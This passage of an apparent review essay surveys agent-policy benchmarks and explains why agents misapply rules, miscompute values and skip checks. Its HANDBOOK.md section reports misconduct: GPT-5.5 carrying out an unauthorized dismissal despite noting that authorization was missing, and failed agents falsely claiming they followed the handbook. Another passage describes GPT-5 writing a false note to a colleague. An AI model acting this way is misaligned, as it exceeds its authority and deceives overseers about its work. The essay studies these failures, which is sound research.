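
In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested exceptions more directly. They took simple rules from government reports, contracts, how-to guides and book summaries, and made them more complex by adding conditions, reversals, exceptions and conflicts. Each of the 96 questions describes a situation that requires five of these rules, and the descriptions average about 750 words. In the main test, the model received a list of 200 rules and had to cite the ones it used.

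In one case, the rules required interest on unpaid fees unless the parties had agreed in writing to suspend collection. The file contained only an email promising to draft such an agreement later, so interest was due. The model correctly found that there was no agreement, but it applied the exception backwards and concluded that the lack of an agreement prevented interest from accruing.

Averaged over 11 models, exceptions were the hardest of the six kinds of change, but only by a little. Models cited the rule and applied it correctly in 34.6% of cases with exceptions, compared with about 36% for reversed conditions, about 37% for added requirements and 42.7% for conflicts, the highest rate. All 11 models ran with reasoning switched off or set low where possible, so they might do better when allowed to reason at length.

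An agent can also miss a prerequisite because it is in a different document from the main rule. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures in the banking domain that later became part of τ³-Bench. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order given, so the pending dispute blocked the increase.

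Order also matters in another task, where the customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account. Closing the first savings account would make the customer ineligible for the business account. Closing the current account would leave the customer with only a 12-day-old account, but the new savings account requires one at least 14 days old. Each rule is simple, but the agent must read all of them before it closes anything.

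### Remembered and outdated rules

An agent may have the right rule available and still rely on what it learned in training. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* by Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tests this with UNDERWRITE, a benchmark from the company Snorkel AI that is set in a fictional insurer. The agent helps an underwriter, the employee who decides whom to insure and on what terms. It can read the insurer's guidelines, query a database of nine tables and ask the underwriter for missing facts.

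One of the harder tasks is to decide whether an applicant counts as a small business. The US government sets a separate size limit for each industry, and the table of limits uses industry codes from 2012. The agent has direct access only to the 2022 codes. It must therefore:

1. find the applicant's 2022 industry code from a description of the business;
2. convert it to the 2012 code through two other tables;
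3. look up whether the limit for that industry concerns staff or annual revenue;
4. get the relevant figure from the underwriter and compare it with the threshold.

The older code applies here, so an agent that always uses the latest version will choose the wrong one. If it looks up the 2022 code directly in the table of limits, it may find nothing or find the limit for a different industry. It could then request the number of staff when the correct limit is based on revenue, and compare a correct figure with the wrong limit.

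The clearest evidence of remembered rules comes from another task, in which the agent recommends further insurance products. The insurer sells only six kinds of cover, but in 58% to 66% of cases GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano recommended products it does not sell. These products are all common in the industry, so they probably came from the models' training data. The mistake also led the two models to ask the underwriter for information the task did not require. The three most accurate models seldom recommended such products.

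Dsouza and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate how surprising each correct answer would be without the insurer's documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 got almost all of the least surprising tasks right but 66% of the most surprising ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell much less, from 92% to 88%. These results are consistent with weaker models falling back on normal industry practice when a company's rules differ from it, but the surprising tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

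An agent may apply an expired rule even when the rule comes from the company's own documents. In one of the banking tasks, several accounts meet a customer's requirements, and the agent has to use current promotions to choose between them. The task is set on 14 November, and the documents include October promotions that ended on 12 November and November promotions that favour different accounts. An agent that finds only the October notices, or doesn't check the date, will recommend the wrong accounts.

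### When the agent has to search

RuleArena and RuleWeaver put the rules in the prompt, while the banking agents had to find them among 698 documents. The average task requires 18.6 documents. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that misses the relevant page can't carry out actions that need those tools.

Shi and colleagues gave agents several ways to search, including keyword search, search by meaning, and a command line for exploring the documents as files. GPT-5.2 with the command line did best, scoring 25.5% on pass^1 (the same as pass@1). No agent with a search tool scored above 13.4% on pass^4.

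An agent can miss the right document because it has misunderstood what to look for. In one case, a customer asked which account paid the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the documents also described bonuses for other accounts. A better search engine might not have helped, because the agents had already narrowed the question to credit cards.

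Inefficient searches and unsupported assumptions like this accounted for about 23% of failures. Another 14.5% came from failing to work out how products affect one another. In one example, agents recommended a savings account whose interest rate rises if the customer also takes a certain credit card, although another account paid more to begin with. About 5% involved doing things in the wrong order, and about 4% came from believing a customer's claim without checking it. These four groups cover less than half of all failures, and a language model produced the explanations behind the figures.

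### A handbook of 1,290 documents

In *χ-Bench* (also written CHI-Bench), Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) tested agents with an even larger set of documents. The agent has a handbook of 1,290 documents containing procedures, insurance policies and medical criteria. The 75 tasks come from US healthcare administration. The agent asks an insurer to approve a treatment, reviews such a request for the insurer, or plans a patient's care.

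The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 28.0% of tasks. The score depends somewhat on which language model grades the work, since a different one passed the same agent on 21.8% of tasks.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the handbook helped by removing parts of it and rerunning the tasks with GPT-5.5. Removing the procedures for each role lowered the model's success rate on insurer reviews from 32.0% to 17.3%, but removing the medical library barely changed it. GPT-5.5 may already have known enough of the medical criteria, or it may have made little use of the library.

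When the agent was requesting approval for a treatment, however, it did slightly better with both parts missing than with only one. With one part left, it checked exhaustively and refused to submit the request if it was still uncertain, but with neither it submitted the request and the grader accepted the result. Each figure comes from only 25 tasks with three trials each, but the pattern suggests that more guidance can make an agent less willing to act.

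The study also distinguishes two errors that can look alike. An agent misreads a criterion if it gets the text of the rule wrong, as it would in the clinic example if it read "27 or more" as "more than 27". It misapplies the criterion if it understands the text but judges the patient's case wrongly, for instance by deciding that the patient's recorded hypertension is not a weight-related condition.

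Misreadings accounted for 13.2% of the 5,886 failed trials across all 30 combinations of model and software. Misapplication was the most common specific error. None of the main failure categories covers retrieval, so some agents that never opened the right document may be counted as cases of poor reasoning.

### Would better search solve the problem?

Better search would prevent some failures, but the agents would still fail most of the banking tasks. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving agents only the documents each task required. The table compares the results with those from command-line search and from putting all 698 documents in the prompt. All figures are percentages, and the first column of figures estimates how much of the required material the agents found when they searched.

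| Model | Required material found | Success with search | Success with all documents | Success with only the required documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.4 | 24.7 | Did not fit | 39.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.9 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.6 | 15.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 75% of trials when it had to search for the right documents. Supplying them raised its success rate by 15 percentage points, equivalent to fixing a fifth of those failures. For GPT-5.2, the gain was equivalent to fixing about a tenth of its failures. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may search or reason better.

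If an agent fails when it is given the right documents, the cause can't be a failure to retrieve them. It isn't always faulty reasoning either, because the agent must still choose the relevant clauses, get facts from the customer, and make every tool call correctly.

The gains may overstate what better search could achieve, because supplying only the required documents also removes every irrelevant one. When GPT-5.2 was given all 698 documents, it had every rule it needed but succeeded less than half as often as when it searched and found under half of the required material. The prompt was nearly 200,000 tokens long, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of irrelevant rules. In RuleArena's much shorter prompts, irrelevant rules caused most of the harm.

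Modest improvements to the search tools did not significantly change success rates. Shi and colleagues tried two: adding a second model to filter the search results, and returning 20 documents per search instead of ten. The agents that found the most material did not always do best, either. Claude Opus 4.5 found considerably more of it than GPT-5.2 but completed about the same share of tasks.

RuleWeaver's results support the same conclusion. It measures recall as the share of the five required rules that the model cited. Unlike RuleArena, it defines precision as the share of cited rules that the model applied correctly. The table gives both measures for questions whose five rules all came from the same kind of source, such as contracts. The answer score, out of 100, also reflects the quality of the reasoning and the final answer.

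| Model | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 74.6 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.9 | 55.1 | 32.5 |

Kimi K2.6 found the most rules but had the lowest answer score of the four, because it misapplied more of the rules it found. Across all questions, the answer score correlated more strongly with precision (rank correlation 0.66) than with recall (0.20). The scoring method explains part of that difference, because the same judge assessed both precision and the answer, and the answer score gives credit for applying rules correctly.

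Yu and colleagues also found that the final answer was faulty in 66% of responses that cited all five required rules, compared with 64% of all responses. This does not prove that finding the right rules is useless, because a model can cite them all by citing a great many. But even when given only the five required rules, MiniMax M2.7 scored 40.5, compared with 25.4 when it had 200 to choose from. Removing the irrelevant rules therefore recovered about a fifth of the points it had lost with 200 rules, much as supplying the right documents did for Claude Opus 4.5.

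Search is likely to help most when it also leaves out rules that look relevant but don't apply. If the clinic's agent searched for "weight programme admission" and got the clauses for adults, children and surgery patients, it would have retrieved the right rule. It would still have to pick it out from the others and notice that the adult clause has a second threshold.

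## Why do agents get the derived quantity wrong?

An agent that has found the right rule can still apply it to a wrong value, and poor arithmetic is only one cause. The agent may use the wrong formula, take the wrong number from a record, confuse units or use an outdated number. It may also round or count days differently from how the policy requires. A calculator prevents none of these errors. RuleArena's tests with Python showed that code correctly computes whatever formula and numbers the model gives it, including wrong ones.

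### A BMI of 29.98

Suppose a clinic's policy admits patients with no weight-related condition only if their BMI is 30 or more. A man in this group who weighs 95 kg and is 1.78 m tall has a BMI of 95 / 1.78² = 29.98, so he doesn't qualify. If the agent rounds to one decimal place, as the clinic's own records might, it gets 30.0, which would qualify him. The policy has no rounding rule, so an agent can calculate correctly and still reach a different decision from the one the clinic intended.

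Other small differences in method or data also change the result.

| How the agent gets the value | BMI | Does he qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 95 kg and 1.78 m, unrounded | 29.98 | No |
| The same, rounded to one decimal place | 30.0 | Yes |
| 95 kg and a recorded height of 5 ft 10 in, converted to 1.778 m | 30.05 | Yes |
| 95 kg and a height rounded to 1.8 m | 29.3 | No |
| 97 kg from an earlier visit and 1.78 m | 30.6 | Yes |

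Only the last row contains an obvious mistake. The same man qualifies if his height is recorded as 5 ft 10 in but not if it is recorded as 1.78 m. At 1.78 m, he would need to weigh 52 grams more to qualify.

Agents can make similar mistakes with dates. Suppose the clinic accepts a weight that is no more than 90 days old. A nurse weighed the man on 1 March, and he applies on 30 May. Ninety days have passed, so the weight is still valid, but an agent that counts both the first day and the last gets 91 and rejects it. An agent can make the same mistake when it checks whether a laboratory result has expired.

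### Why accurate numbers can give wrong decisions

An error reverses a decision only if it puts the agent's value on the wrong side of the threshold. If the minimum BMI for admission is 30, an agent can underestimate a BMI of 40 by up to 25% and still admit the patient, but underestimating a BMI of 30.5 by 2% leads to a refusal.

The table shows four invented patients without a weight-related condition. A grader checks each BMI and accepts errors of up to 5%.

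| True BMI | Agent's value | Error | Does the grader accept it? | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.0 | 34.0 | 15% too low | No | Admits, correctly |
| 22.0 | 26.4 | 20% too high | No | Refuses, correctly |
| 30.5 | 29.5 | 3.3% too low | Yes | Refuses, wrongly |
| 29.98 | 30.10 | 0.4% too high | Yes | Admits, wrongly |

The grader accepts exactly the two values that lead to wrong decisions. Average numerical accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent decides correctly, unless we also know how many cases are close to the threshold.

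### Calculating scores from patient notes

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can read a patient note and compute a clinical value from it. Its 1,047 questions cover 55 calculators that doctors often use. Of these, 36 apply an equation, such as the one for LDL cholesterol, and 19 add up points for criteria such as age and medical history. The notes average about 530 words. Each question names the calculator but not its formula, so the model has to recall the formula, find the inputs and do the arithmetic. Most answers from equations count as correct within 5%, while point scores and dates must match exactly.

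GPT-4 did best in 2024, answering 20.8% of questions correctly without reasoning, 37.9% with reasoning, and 50.9% with reasoning and a worked example for the same calculator. Khandekar and colleagues then had GPT-4 classify the first error in each wrong answer. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all GPT-4's answers with reasoning.

| First error | Without an example | With an example |
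|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or scoring rule | 35 | 20 |
| Wrong input from the note | 19 | 13 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8 | 16 |
| All errors | 62 | 49 |

In one arithmetic error, GPT-4 had the right formula and inputs for LDL cholesterol but calculated 215 − 10 − 385/5 as 142 instead of 128. In one input error, it found no mention of a blood clot in the lungs, although the note described a scan showing several.

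As in RuleTrek's error analysis, only the earliest error counts, so an arithmetic mistake that follows a wrong formula isn't counted. Once the worked example supplied the formula, more of GPT-4's arithmetic mistakes were counted, but the example probably didn't make it worse at arithmetic.

### Errors in the answer key

Many of the benchmark's reference answers were themselves wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, December 2025) reports an audit in which Gemini 2.5 Pro recomputed every answer without seeing the original. The model could search the web and run code. It answered each question five times, and the researchers generally kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed.

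This produced answers to 887 questions. In 220 cases the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the model labelled the note as lacking the necessary information or unsuited to the calculation. At least 27% of the 1,047 reference answers were therefore probably wrong or impossible to compute.

Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases. Their answers agreed with 37 of the recomputed answers and 10 of the originals. The originals were more accurate overall than 10 out of 50, because the researchers chose cases where the two sets of answers disagreed. The recomputed answers also contain errors, and five runs of one model can all misread a rule in the same way.

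The faults in the answer key resemble the mistakes that models make. In one case, the key seems to have used a patient's haemoglobin level as the albumin level. In another, a program double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. A third answer applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

Some questions have more than one defensible answer. A note may describe several visits, and the question may not specify which one to use. Official formulas also change. Older US guidance uses a factor of 12 to convert methadone doses above 60 mg a day to their morphine equivalent, while current guidance uses 4.7. A daily dose of 80 mg is therefore equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 376 mg under the current guidance. Some states still publish the older factor, so an agent has to identify which version its policy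 uses.

The faulty answers made models look worse than they were. Four leading models that Ye and colleagues tested in February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original key, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised one. Some of the errors counted against GPT-4 in 2024 were probably correct answers too, so the split between formula, input and arithmetic errors is only a rough guide.

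A second audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), found more than 20 faults in the code that computes the reference answers. One program multiplied where a unit conversion required division. Another misspelled "liver disease", so it gave no patient points for it. A third set a threshold for a blood test one unit too low. If a calculation is handed to faulty code, the same mistake can therefore be repeated for every patient.

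### What remains when the formula is known

Krohn-Grimberghe also measured how much models improve when they don't have to recall the formula. He used a corrected version of the benchmark and added each calculator's formula, scoring rules and expected units to the prompt. The score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. GLM-4.7's score rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of a quarter of the questions.

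Part of this gain may have come from telling the model which version of a formula to use, rather than from supplying a formula it didn't know. Several calculators have more than one valid version, such as the 2009 and 2021 equations for kidney function, and the added text specified the one the grader expected. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong inputs, sometimes from the wrong hospital admission, or imprecise arithmetic.

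GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong under the best prompt. If GPT-5.2 could also solve every question that GLM-4.6V got right, which Krohn-Grimberghe did not test, it would score 94.7%. He attributed 19 of the 58 remaining failures to faults in the benchmark. These results are more relevant than the 2024 scores to an agent with a policy, because such an agent can often look up the formula.

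Wrong inputs can cause many errors even when a program does all the arithmetic. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a program for each medical calculator and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to extract the inputs. Qwen3-8B extracted 97.47% of the inputs correctly, but only 86.73% of the final answers were correct.

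The calculators need about six inputs on average. If each input is right 97.47% of the time and errors are independent, all six will be right about 86% of the time. Input errors alone could therefore explain a gap of this size. However, some wrong inputs don't change the answer, and Zhong and colleagues found that answers in the wrong form also caused failures.

### Tax returns as long chains of values

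A tax return contains many derived quantities, and most depend on earlier ones. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information needed to complete 51 fairly simple US federal returns. A return counted as correct only if every checked line matched exactly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of lines right but only 32% of returns. With an error of up to $5 allowed on each line, it got 52% of returns right.

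Many of the small errors came from a rounding convention. The instructions require taxpayers with taxable incomes below $100,000 to look up their tax in a table, but the models often applied the tax rates directly. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 correctly added 10% of the first $16,550 to 12% of the remaining $9,450 and got $2,789. The table gives $2,792, because it charges everyone between $26,000 and $26,050 the tax due on $26,025.

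Other errors spread from one form to the next. In one return, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed a taxpayer's income as a percentage of the federal poverty level to calculate a health-insurance credit. It used the 2024 level of $15,060, but the 2024 form requires the 2023 level of $14,580. It therefore got 187% instead of 193%, which caused further mistakes on that form, on the form that used its result and on the main return. Models also often misjudged who was eligible for the credits for children and for low earners.

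Newer models still get many tax returns wrong. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested them on returns for the 2025 tax year in *Law And Order*. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Returns exactly right, no web search | Returns exactly right, with web search | Lines right, with web search | Returns within $5 on every line, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 88.6 | 78 |
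| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 89.0 | 76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 84.4 | 64 |

The gains from web search suggest that many errors came from missing or outdated rules and amounts, since search does not make a model better at arithmetic. For example, a new law raised the basic limit on the deduction for state and local taxes from $10,000 to $40,000 for 2025. A model that used the old limit could calculate the wrong tax even if its arithmetic was correct.

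The tax forms that Han and colleagues studied have 1,847 boxes. The taxpayer's own information fills 1,021 of them, and the rest depend on chains of up to 30 steps. GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in the longer chains, though the formulas in those chains may also be harder.

One wrong formula can make most tax returns incorrect. In another test, Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 turn the 2024 forms into a program, which then filled in the returns. The program got 91% of boxes right but only 35% of returns, mainly because its refund formula was wrong, which made the return incorrect for every taxpayer who was due a refund.

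An intermediate error can also leave the result unchanged. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 cases in which the agent must ask a simulated taxpayer for some of the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of cases, the highest share of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right in 81.8%, so in at least 17% of cases it must have reached the right outcome despite getting a checked field wrong.

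For example, an error in medical expenses may not change the tax, because taxpayers usually deduct either a fixed standard deduction or the total of certain expenses, whichever is larger. If the standard deduction is $15,750 and the expenses come to $9,000, a $2,000 error in the medical expenses changes nothing. If the expenses come to $15,000, the same error can push the total above the standard deduction and change the tax. As with a BMI threshold, the effect depends on how close the two amounts are.

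### When a correct value goes out of date

An agent can calculate a value correctly and still be wrong by the time it acts. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested this with insurance claims. The agent must approve the smaller of two amounts:

approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current limit)

The deductible is the part of the loss that the customer pays. After the agent has seen the limit and started the form, the test software changes the limit without notifying the agent. The instructions require the agent to use the policy in force at approval, and it can reopen the policy page at any time.

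Suppose a customer claims $5,000, the deductible is $500 and the limit is $4,000. The agent correctly calculates a payment of $4,000. If the limit then falls to $3,000, the correct payment is $3,000. If the limit instead rises to $6,000, the correct payment is $4,500, the claim minus the deductible, so the agent can't just use the new limit as the payment. For a claim of $2,500, the payment is $2,000 under all three limits, so an agent that missed the change would still get it right.

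Each model worked on ten claims under two conditions. In one, it received no further information about the policy. In the other, the software showed it the current policy again just before approval.

| Model | Successes with no further information | Successes with the policy shown again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

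Without further information, Sonnet 5 used the old limit in nine of ten runs. It requested the policy again after the change in only one run, while Opus 5 did so in all ten. The models seem to differ in whether they checked the limit again, not in how well they calculated.

With only ten claims and one run per condition, the rates are uncertain. Sonnet 5's improvement is statistically significant on its own but not after a correction for all 12 tests in the study. Gemini received the screens differently from the Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking.

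Opus 5 did not always check again. In a second experiment, it had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed after the model had seen it. Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 cases without further information, and in two when the software displayed a reminder to check and a link, which the model followed only once. It succeeded in 15 when the software displayed the new location. Unlike the insurance instructions, the booking instructions did not explicitly tell the model to use the information in force at the time, which may explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

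Sonnet 5 had to look at the policy page again to find the error. If it had only rechecked its calculation, it would have subtracted the deductible, compared the result with the old limit and reached the same answer.

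## Why do agents skip a check or act against its result?

An agent can violate a policy even when it has access to the right rule and accurate records. The clinic's agent would skip a check if it relied on a patient's statement that she had hypertension and enrolled her without opening her diagnoses. It would act against the check's result if it opened them, found no qualifying condition and enrolled her anyway.

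### HANDBOOK.md

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on policies as long as those of real companies. The benchmark, from the company Surge AI, has 65 tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Experts wrote handbooks for ten fictional companies, and every task uses an altered version of one, so an agent can't pass by remembering a handbook from its training. For example, a laboratory result may stay valid for six months in one version and twelve in another. The handbooks are 20 to 124 pages long, with a median of 37.

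The requests are short and ordinary, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook. The agent works with files, email, Slack, a calendar and other office software, and it can't ask the user for help. An average run takes about 17 steps and 30 tool calls.

Small programs grade each trial against a list of criteria for its task. There are 824 criteria in total, about 13 per task. Of these, 592 test whether the agent did what the handbook requires, and 232 test whether it avoided what the handbook forbids. In one task, the agent must schedule interviews with three departing employees. The calendar must end up with exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus the three interviews, and the mailbox must still contain the same seven messages.

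Panavas and colleagues tested 20 models, ten of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 30 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task four times, and a trial passed only if it met every criterion. The best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort, passed 36.2% of trials. No other company's model passed more than 23.5%. These results date from July 2026. The best score a month earlier was 21.9%, so newer models may already do much better.

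Many failed trials missed only one criterion. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion per trial, the scores of the leading models in the June release roughly doubled. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort rose from 21.9% to about 46%, although GPT-5.5 rose only from 21.5% to about 32%. If a task's 13 criteria failed independently, both models would have reached about 57%. Missed criteria must therefore cluster in certain trials, especially for GPT-5.5. They can cluster because some tasks are harder than others and because one bad decision can break several criteria.

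The study reports no scores for people, so it is hard to judge how poor these scores are. Careful employees might also struggle to meet 13 exact criteria after reading a long handbook. The study didn't include a version of the tasks with a short policy either, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the handbook's length.

Strict grading can also fail an agent for a harmless extra action. For example, an agent would fail if it scheduled all three interviews correctly and then emailed the employees to tell them. Panavas and colleagues write that the missed criterion is often an important control, such as an approval, but they don't give a count.

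### Three failures, step by step

One finance task concerns suspense items, which are amounts that accountants have not yet assigned to the right account. Any item above $5,000 needs a manager's approval in a particular Slack channel. For one item of $7,500, the only approval came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort, handled the item as follows:

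1. It flagged the item as one that needed approval.
2. It found the approval message, which came from the account U005.
3. It looked up five Slack users to find out who had posted the message.
4. It suspected, correctly, that U005 was the junior analyst.
5. It changed its mind and decided that U005 was Marcus Vance, the finance controller.
6. It cleared the item and told the real controller that every item above $5,000 had a documented approval.

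The agent had retrieved every fact it needed but made a mistake when matching the account to a person. Its later actions were consistent with that mistaken conclusion. The error is more like miscalculating a BMI than deciding to ignore a rule.

In a second task, a pharmacy has to ask an insurer to approve a treatment. The handbook forbids staff to submit the request without a laboratory result no more than six months old. The sample dates from 29 September 2025 and the task takes place on 30 March 2026, so the result is one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the result, although the sample date was also in the file's name. Opening the file might not have prevented the error, because the sample was 182 days old and an agent that took six months to mean half of 365 days would have accepted it.

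The third task is set in a university's human resources department. Staff may begin an involuntary dismissal only with written authorization from the HR director or the employee relations specialist. The vice-president of administration, who holds neither position, sends an email ordering the immediate dismissal of an employee. The agent should hold the request and refer it to someone with authority.

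GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. It filed the ticket, revoked the employee's access, requested the final pay, announced the departure on Slack and updated the staff list. In one trial, at its highest reasoning setting, it searched for written authorization from the two named people, noted that there was none, and went ahead.

Of the three agents, only GPT-5.5 acted against a finding it had stated correctly and never withdrawn. Opus 4.8 replaced a correct finding with a false one, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had no finding to act on.

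### More reasoning and false reports

Increasing reasoning effort brought small and uneven gains. The table shows the percentage of trials passed by the ten models that Panavas and colleagues tested at two levels of effort.

| Model | Default effort | Higher effort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.2 | 36.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5 | 23.5 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 0 |
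| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 | 21.9 | +3.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7 | 10.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.2 | 11.2 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 10.4 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.9 | 9.2 | +2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | +1.1 |

Seven of the ten models improved, which suggests that extra effort helps a little on average. But each score comes from 260 trials, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. The default settings may also include some reasoning, so the table doesn't show how the models would do without reasoning.

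Panavas and colleagues suggest that more reasoning helps when an agent has failed to draw a conclusion, but not when it has failed to read something. The pharmacy case fits this, since the agent needed to open a file or at least notice its name. In the finance case, longer reasoning gave the agent an opportunity to abandon the right answer. These are interpretations of single runs, and the study did not test them.

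In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently claiming it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Gemini 3.5 Flash reported that it had handled the pharmacy case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". GPT-5.5 described the unauthorized dismissal as completing required actions.

A false report can follow from an earlier mistake. Once Opus 4.8 had mistaken U005 for the controller, its claim that every large item had an approval agreed with its reasoning. An earlier mistake can't explain the false report from the GPT-5.5 run that had noted the missing authorization. In either case, a manager who read only the agent's summary would have no reason to look further. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing strict rules with program code outside the model.

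### Correct outcomes that hide a skipped check

HANDBOOK.md can detect that an agent didn't open a file only if this leads to a wrong result. If the laboratory sample had been a week newer, the same request would have been correct even if Gemini 3.5 Flash had sent it without looking at the sample.

Cao and colleagues found procedural faults in 27% to 78% of successful τ-bench runs, and skipped checks were only some of them. In the airline domain, forbidden actions, wrong decisions and missing checks together made up 35% of GPT-5's faults, while misstatements of the policy made up 30%. The corresponding shares were 30% and 48% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, and 24% and 26% for Mistral-Large-3.

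In one run that passed, GPT-5 checked a customer's status and then contradicted the result. The customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member, which would have entitled her to compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The run passed because GPT-5 had made the lookup and changed nothing in the database. At a real airline, the colleague might have trusted the note and paid her.

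Such faults also make agents look more consistent than they are. GPT-5's pass^4 in retail falls from 58% to 24% if every trial must also be free of these faults.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) isolated skipped checks using ToolGuard, an existing tool that turns a written policy into code for checking each change to a record. To decide whether an agent may cancel a booking under the 24-hour rule, for example, the code has to read the time of the booking. The researchers ran this code on finished conversations. If it needed a fact that no earlier lookup had supplied, the agent had acted without that fact. This counted as a near miss if the run's final outcome was correct.

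They tested six models on a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks, with four trials per task. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the most informative because a run can contain a near miss only if the agent changes a record.

| Model | Runs that broke a rule | Near misses, all runs | Near misses, runs that changed a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 12.0 | 8.5 | 17.3 |
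| Kimi K2.5 | 19.5 | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 18.2 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7 | 6.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-5 chat broke the fewest rules but had the highest rate of near misses. The model with the most compliant outcomes can therefore also be the one that relies most on luck.

The check agents skipped most often was looking up a new flight's status before moving a customer onto it. They also charged or refunded the payment method from the original booking without checking that it was still in the customer's account. Rabinovich and colleagues added the flight-status tool themselves, so the rates of skipped checks depend partly on which tools they supplied.

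The method agreed with one researcher's labels on all of the roughly 400 runs by two of the models. But it detects only missing lookups, so an agent that opened a booking and ignored its date would count as informed. The true number of lucky successes is therefore probably higher.

Customers can cause near misses by telling the agent something it is supposed to check. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic where Gold members pay less for an appointment. When a patient asking for an appointment mentioned being a Gold member, nearly every model they tried worked out the price without checking the membership. The price is right if the patient is honest, but anyone who falsely claims to be a member also gets the discount.

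### When models act against their own reasoning

Researchers call it a "knowing-doing gap" when a model works out the right action and then takes a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this gap in a gambling game. The player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each of which pays random rewards around its own unknown average. A standard strategy scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses that button more often. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

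Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this strategy, compute the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in 87% of its decisions. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and about 60% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

This gap may be specific to the game. When the player started by trying every button once, Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the standard strategy. So its main weakness was that it tried too few unknown options, which an agent with a policy rarely has to try. Gemma 2 also dates from 2024, and the study included none of the leading commercial models.

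Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker to find which step fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance at which staying in would break even, a rule for comparing them, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below break-even, raise if it was more than five percentage points above, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet. In one hand, the model estimated a 42% chance of winning against a break-even of 16.7% and restated the rule correctly. It then decided to call because the hand seemed marginal, although the rule required a raise.

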